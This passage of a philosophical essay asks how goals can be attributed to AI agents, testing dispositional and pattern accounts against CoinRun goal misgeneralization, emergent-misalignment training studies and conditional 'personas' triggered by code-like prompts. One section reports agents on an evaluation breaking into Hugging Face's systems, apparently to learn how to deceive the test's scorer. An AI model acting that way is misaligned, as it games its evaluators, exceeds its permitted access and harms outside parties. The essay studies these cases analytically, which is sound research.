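An animal's goal is harder to identify when other animals are involved. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer needs to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which may depend on what the other mouse expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

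These are good reasons to doubt that a mouse has exactly one goal that we could describe in full. But they don't show that every description is as good as any other. If the mouse walked past cheese in every maze, hungry or not, we would be wrong to say it was after cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. That seems right, but two observers who use the same model and the same mazes should get the same result, so the fit is not just a matter of opinion. A supporter of the pattern account could accept almost everything Rajcic and Søgaard say and still call the goal real.

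Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be read from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. A simpler explanation is that many sets of weights can do the same job. Testing the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task each had learned. So the experiment is evidence against looking for a goal in the raw weights, but not against there being a fact about what each network does.

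Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) responded to such criticisms in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's internals. They accept that an experimenter could in principle identify a goal from behaviour if she could design any environment and the agent saw everything, pursued its goal perfectly and generalised perfectly to new environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language models.

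Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move around a grid, shown as text, to reach a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. We can't tell from these runs whether the key was only a means of opening the door or also a goal in itself. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of those runs.

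A dispositionalist would say that the agent has a tendency to go for keys, but that it may be too weak to count as wanting them. The pattern account leads to a similar conclusion. Knowing that the agent picks up the key 67 per cent of the time saves about 0.09 bits per run compared with treating the choice between two paths as a coin toss. Adding a second goal that takes 30 bits to state would therefore shorten the record only after about 340 runs.

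Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that it contained a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. If an agent runs the wrong way and its internal map puts the goal in that direction, we have some reason to think it was mistaken about where the goal was rather than that it wanted something else.

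Both accounts can use an agent's internal map as evidence about what it would do next. However, suppose two agents would behave identically in every situation, and only their internal maps suggested different goals. A representationalist could say that their goals differ, but neither a supporter of the pattern account nor a dispositionalist who counts only dispositions to act could say so.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

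In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be doing a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves it succeeded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to find the answers, which would have been an obvious explanation.

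Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote while reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting shared infrastructure or credentials.

The agents' situation also supports this explanation. They had already worked out how the test generated its flags, so they didn't need to steal them. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. But they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them if they had got the flag by cheating. In the days before the attack, they had spent much of their time looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

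This belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone who didn't know about the false belief might conclude that the agents didn't care about passing, since they didn't submit those flags. METR therefore had to infer the agents' goal and beliefs together. The false belief belongs in the explanation because it accounts for a lot of otherwise puzzling behaviour, unlike the belief that one particular coin was a decoy.

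The agents' later behaviour is weaker evidence. Their interest in Hugging Face fell after they failed to find anything useful about the scorer, as we would expect if they wanted information about it. But many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warns that these were often unreliable.

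The rival motives partly overlap. An agent that wanted to understand the scorer and an agent that wanted solutions would both have been trying to get a passing score, and both would have had reason to look for passwords and download private data. Rajcic and Søgaard describe this problem, since we can state the goal as "pass the test", "pass by tricking the scorer" or "pass by tricking the scorer with information from Hugging Face".

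A dispositionalist distinguishes the motives by what the agents would have done if someone had given them the scorer's code just before the attack. Agents that only wanted to understand the scorer would have had little reason to continue, while agents that wanted solutions or credentials would have gone ahead. The best way to find out would be to restore some of the agents to that point and give them the code. METR couldn't do this with the main model involved because the investigators couldn't run it. On the dispositional account, there may still be a fact about what each agent would have done, and it could differ between agents. "Mainly to understand the scorer" could be true of the group even if some of its members were after something else.

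On the pattern account, the right motive to attribute to the agents is the one that makes their behaviour easier to predict. Both motives predict that they would try to get into Hugging Face. But only the interest in the scorer explains why agents that already had their flags, and believed that their tasks had no proper solution, would join in. This makes it the better interpretation on the evidence so far, whereas in Ella's case neither man's record is better than the other's. A supporter of the pattern account could still say that some agents were partly looking for credentials, if assuming so helped to predict which files they opened.

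## What the accounts predict when conditions change

The coin agent is a simplified version of a real one, and researchers have already tried moving the real agent's coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the agent's game, CoinRun. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on as many new ones as they like. Keeping the coin on the far right was fine for testing whether agents could cope with unfamiliar layouts, but it also let an agent do perfectly without looking for the coin.

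### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past pits and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It did the same when they repeated the training with different random choices.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so this rate does not show that the agent wanted it. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. The agent's advantage was 3.63 percentage points, equal to about 8 per cent of the coins the random program missed. Armstrong and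 colleagues think this advantage may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

More varied training can prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for moved coins much more often if they had placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In those levels, getting the coin and reaching the end earn different rewards, so the training algorithm can favour one over the other. A little variety isn't always enough, though. In a similar experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. It still tended to rely on the location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around that corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

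Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tried a different remedy using the company's own method. The method used unrewarded play in 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand side. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each candidate. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got 71.70 per cent of moved coins and would turn back for one it had passed. A company's test of its own method needs independent confirmation, but it is interesting that one choice between two pictures could provide information missing from 100,000 levels.

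"Move right" fits the original agent's behaviour better than "reach the end". Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

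### A wrong goal or a lost ability?

Researchers call what happened in CoinRun goal misgeneralization. Suppose R is the reward the engineers used, R′ is some other reward, and π_R and π_R′ are the best policies for each. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent with policy π misgeneralizes if there is an R′ such that:

in training: π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′

under the new conditions: π ≈ π_R′, but π is not close to π_R

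An agent that just gets stuck when conditions change has lost an ability, and it doesn't meet this definition because there is no sensible R′ that it pursues well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in an agent that other researchers had built. Training rewarded the agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and lost points at every wrong sphere. The second failure was worse for its score, since an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores around zero.

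To make the distinction measurable, Langosco and colleagues used the "agents and devices" method of Orseau and colleagues. By this test, an agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward but its moves are still more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. They tried the test on artificial paths through a grid. When the paths went straight to where the goal used to be, describing them as an agent's took less than half as many bits as describing them as a device's, and the method gave "agent" a probability of 0.9999. When the paths wandered at random until they met a memorised route, that probability was about 0.07.

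The test directly applies the pattern account, since it treats a goal as whatever makes behaviour easier to describe. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task, a condition that a dispositionalist would find more natural. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training or a better prompt would quickly get the system to do the task well. The coin agent meets the condition if it could learn to go to moved coins much faster than an untrained agent could. In Schwitzgebel's terms, it would then have the capacity but not the tendency.

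### Scoring the coin agent again

Suppose the engineers test the coin agent on 100 levels with a moved coin, and it goes to the end in 90 and to the coin in 10. They also test it on 100 levels with no coin, and it heads for the end in 95. These results provide the two figures missing from its profile. We can also fill in a profile for "wants to reach the end", using the same weights.

| Condition | Weight | Match with "wants the coin" | Match with "wants to reach the end" |
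|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the far end | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The coin is somewhere else | 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| There is no coin | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Something blocks the usual route | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The scores are:

coin: (0.95 + 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.80) / 8 = 2.95 / 8 ≈ 0.37

end: (0.95 + 3 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.80) / 8 = 7.15 / 8 ≈ 0.89

A dispositionalist would conclude that the agent wants to reach the end and doesn't want the coin, or wants it only slightly.

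"Get the coin" fares better under the pattern account. Over the 1,000 training levels and the 100 new ones, predictions based on this goal are wrong 50 + 90 = 140 times, and these errors take about 605 bits to record. Predictions based on "reach the end" are wrong 50 + 10 = 60 times, and these errors take about 336 bits. If each goal takes 30 bits to state, the totals are 635 and 366 bits. Both are well below the 1,100 bits of a plain list, so both goals pass Dennett's test.

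The result changes if the engineers run 1,000 levels with moved coins and the agent behaves the same way. "Get the coin" is then wrong in 950 of the 2,000 levels, and recording those exceptions takes about 1,996 bits. Adding the 30 bits for stating the goal brings the total to about 2,026 bits, slightly more than a plain list takes.

| Levels in the record | Plain list | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end" |
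|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 usual | 1,000 | 316 | 316 |
| 1,000 usual, 100 with a moved coin | 1,100 | 635 | 366 |
| 1,000 usual, 1,000 with a moved coin | 2,000 | 2,026 | 799 |

"Get the coin" stops being a real pattern after about 785 levels with moved coins, although, as with the red gem, nothing in the agent changes at that point. Counting what the agent would do instead of what it did only means that someone has to choose how many of the possible levels have a moved coin.

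We could keep "get the coin" as the goal in the larger record by using one error rate for ordinary levels and another for levels with moved coins. Saying that the agent wants the coin but fails to get a moved one 90 per cent of the time takes no more bits for the exceptions than saying that it wants to reach the end. But this description works only because it includes the fact that the agent runs past moved coins.

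Even the stricter test, on which a better description can make a pattern redundant, may count "get the coin" as real, at least in Suñé and Martínez's version. "Get the coin" seems redundant because it doesn't help us predict anything else once we know that the agent heads for the end. But their version excludes a pattern only if the rival is simpler, and these two goals take about as long to state. It also counts a pattern as real if it is indispensable for at least one genuine set of data, and the 1,000 training levels are a genuine set.

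The requirement that a pattern be projectible is more helpful. Predictions based on the goal "get the coin" would be wrong nine times out of ten in levels where the coin has been moved, but would work very well in new levels of the usual kind. A pattern can be projectible to some conditions and not others, so a supporter of the pattern account still has to say which conditions matter.

The dispositional account has a similar problem with its weights. An engineer who rarely moves the coin might use weights of 3, 1, 1 and 3. "Wants the coin" would then score about 0.68, while "wants to reach the end" would stay at about 0.89. The score also depends on which levels count as "the coin is somewhere else", because that condition includes levels where the coin is on the agent's route. If we filled in this row with the real CoinRun agent's rate of getting a moved coin, 0.59, "wants the coin" would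 score 0.55. If we counted only the coins that the simple program missed, the entry would be at most about 0.08, and the score would be 0.36.

The ranking of the two goals is more stable than either goal's score. "Wants to reach the end" does at least as well in every row of the profile, so it can't score lower under any choice of weights. It also gives fewer wrong predictions for any record that includes moved coins at these rates. Both accounts therefore give a firm answer about which goal fits the agent better, but whether the other fits well enough to count as a goal at all depends on our choices.

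The accounts also differ on levels without a coin. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so a random walk looks the same as a search. Similarly, "get the coin" predicts nothing about what the agent will do in a level without one. On the pattern account, heading for the end of such a level doesn't contradict the goal, although the goal doesn't shorten the list of moves either. On the profile account, the same behavior counts against the goal, because people don't expect someone who wants a coin to rush to a place that has none.

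### Forecasts before the shift

All of this scoring came after the engineers had moved the coin. It would be more useful to know beforehand what the agent was going to do.

If the engineers have only the 1,000 training levels, a dispositionalist can fill in two rows of the profile, but those rows imply nothing about the other two. The agent might follow moved coins or ignore them. It might also do something more complicated, such as following coins on the ground but not on platforms, or turning back only for coins it has just passed. I will call behaviour like this splintered, because different conditions bring out different aims. A profile can describe splintered behaviour as easily as any other kind.

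A supporter of the pattern account has two short descriptions of the training record, and each implies that the agent will pursue one thing wherever the coin is. If she trusts shorter descriptions more, she will expect coherent pursuit of one of them. A common rule is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit. Suppose "follow coins, but only on the ground" takes 10 bits more to state than "follow coins". She will consider the longer description about 1,000 times less likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024) before seeing any level that could distinguish the two.

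Neither account strictly entails the forecast it suggests. A dispositionalist can point out that the dispositions in a stereotype usually go together, so an agent that has some of them will probably have the rest. But the evidence for this comes mostly from people and animals, and a trained network may be different. A supporter of the pattern account can accept a splintered pattern if the data support one, though she has no reason to expect it in advance.

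The results from small agents are mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which is fairly coherent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that behaved less coherently. It earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so its training was consistent with any goal from "prefer shields while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields, but less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred them. Schwitzgebel could easily call this an in-between case.

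### Short for whom?

Even if we correctly forecast that the agent will behave coherently, we still need to determine which goal it will pursue. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" are about equally short in English and fit the training levels equally well, so we can't use compactness to choose between them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* bases its proof about imitating an evaluator on a general result about any two objectives that the same policies serve best throughout training. In such cases, a training method that doesn't favor some fully capable agents over others may produce one that pursues the wrong objective after training, but the result doesn't establish how likely this is. The CoinRun agent's consistent preference for the end of the level shows that real training methods do favor some of these agents over others.

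A policy can be easy to describe but hard to learn. A training algorithm changes the weights in small steps that improve performance, so it tends to find policies that are easy to reach from the starting weights. To get the coin wherever it is, a network has to pick out a small group of pixels and steer towards it from any direction, whereas to reach the end of the level it can mostly press "right" and deal with obstacles as they appear. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. An observer who already has the word "coin" can easily overlook how much a network has to learn before it can pursue a coin.

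"Find the yellow thing" and "find the line" are equally simple instructions, but the agent in the maze nearly always followed the colour rather than the shape. An observer could have predicted this from knowing which features such networks learn most easily, but not from her own preference for short descriptions.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models offer a harder test because their training could generalise in far more ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where narrow training on bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in many other areas.

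A profile based on the training data would have included only "writes insecure code when asked for code", leaving open what the model would say about history or medicine. Someone looking for a compact pattern might have predicted better by guessing that the model had become generally malicious, since "cause harm" is shorter than "cause harm, but only in code". But she might equally have guessed that it had become a careless programmer, which is just as short a description, and expected no trouble outside programming.

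Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, investigated why training favours the broad result. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Training a version that misbehaved only about medicine proved surprisingly difficult. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they reduced the share of bad advice enough to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

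Researchers trained a model to give bad advice only on medical questions by adding a penalty for any change in how it answered questions on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow policy, but training didn't produce it without the penalty.

Turner and colleagues then found that the broad version had a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow version, even though it needed smaller changes to the model's weights. Its performance also deteriorated more slowly when they added random noise to the weight changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow version, it became broadly misaligned too.

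The lower loss is the most surprising of these results, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine should fit medical examples just as well. A member of the team suggested an explanation in the discussion below the post. The narrow version has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives a bad answer, and it may occasionally fail to. The usual measure of loss penalises rare but confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow version gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 95 cases out of 100 but only 0.01 in the other five, while the broad version always gives it 0.8. The average losses in bits are:

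narrow: 0.95 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.48

broad: log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32

The narrow version gives the training answer a higher probability on average, but its loss is also higher. This could be part of the explanation, but the team had not yet tested the idea. Another reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions.

In this case, the policy that was easier to learn also has the shorter description. But Turner and colleagues found the result surprising because people don't put bad medical advice in the same class as a wish to dominate the world. The model seems to have learned a broad concept of misalignment before it was trained on the medical examples, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how similar a model's internal representations of different texts are, to test whether the broad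 generalisation would be surprising to someone who used the original model's categories. If it wouldn't, forecasters would do better to study the model's categories than their own.

The misaligned model is also less coherent than "it wants to cause harm" suggests. If it gives misaligned answers to 40 per cent of general questions, someone who expects harm every time will be wrong more often than right. Even using the overall rate, recording which answers were misaligned would take about 0.97 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a plain list. The training clearly changed the model's dispositions across many subjects, but that is a weaker effect than giving it one goal that it pursues everywhere.

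### Evidence of splintering

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the bad behaviour often appeared only in contexts that resembled the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck or said they were bored on a road trip. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

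Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect with insecure code. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked for the answers in a template that looked like Python code, 22.3 per cent were misaligned. The effect could survive a later round of training on 10,000 harmless examples. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", or characters that appear only when something in the prompt triggers them.

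The pattern account can describe this behaviour once the data have been collected. Suppose we have 1,000 answers, half of them with the code template, and the misalignment rates are 22.3 per cent with it and 0.4 per cent without. Recording which answers were misaligned takes about 510 bits using one overall rate, and about 402 using a separate rate for each kind of prompt. Including the condition saves 108 bits, so it is worthwhile even if the condition takes 30 or 40 bits to state. But someone who had seen only the usual questions would have had no reason to include it, and her preference for short descriptions would have led her to call the model safe.

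A dispositionalist wouldn't have been committed to that conclusion, but her account wouldn't have given her a reason to try a code template either. The best clue was in the training data. The models misbehaved when a prompt shared features with the examples that had taught them to misbehave, which suggests testing a model on prompts that resemble the worst parts of its training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked for splintering across kinds of bad behaviour. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they measured how far training had moved the model from its original rate, r, towards the worst possible rate:

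shift = (new rate − r) / (1 − r)

For example, if a model was deceptive in 50 per cent of its answers before training and in 70 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

They then compared these profiles with the single misalignment rate that most researchers report, which comes from eight general questions. The single rate was a good guide to the overall size of the change, with a correlation of 0.84, but a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. They usually differed most on deception.

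These results support part of each forecast. One number accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the profiles, which would be unlikely if training had changed each behaviour independently. But the remaining 40 per cent is too much for the models to differ only in how malicious they became. Some of the changes may also reflect lost ability. The model with the largest average shift, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and a model that knows less will give more false answers whatever its aims. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

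*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives more reason to be cautious about broad descriptions. It reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. A forecaster who thought in terms of goals would be unlikely to consider answer length.

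Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They tried several training schedules on the same narrow data, looking for a better-behaved model with a similar loss, but found no strong example. However, they could partly predict how a model would score on particular questions after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand. Neither account of goals would have supplied that prediction, but a dispositionalist could use it to fill in a model's profile, and a supporter of the pattern account could use it to decide which short descriptions to take seriously.
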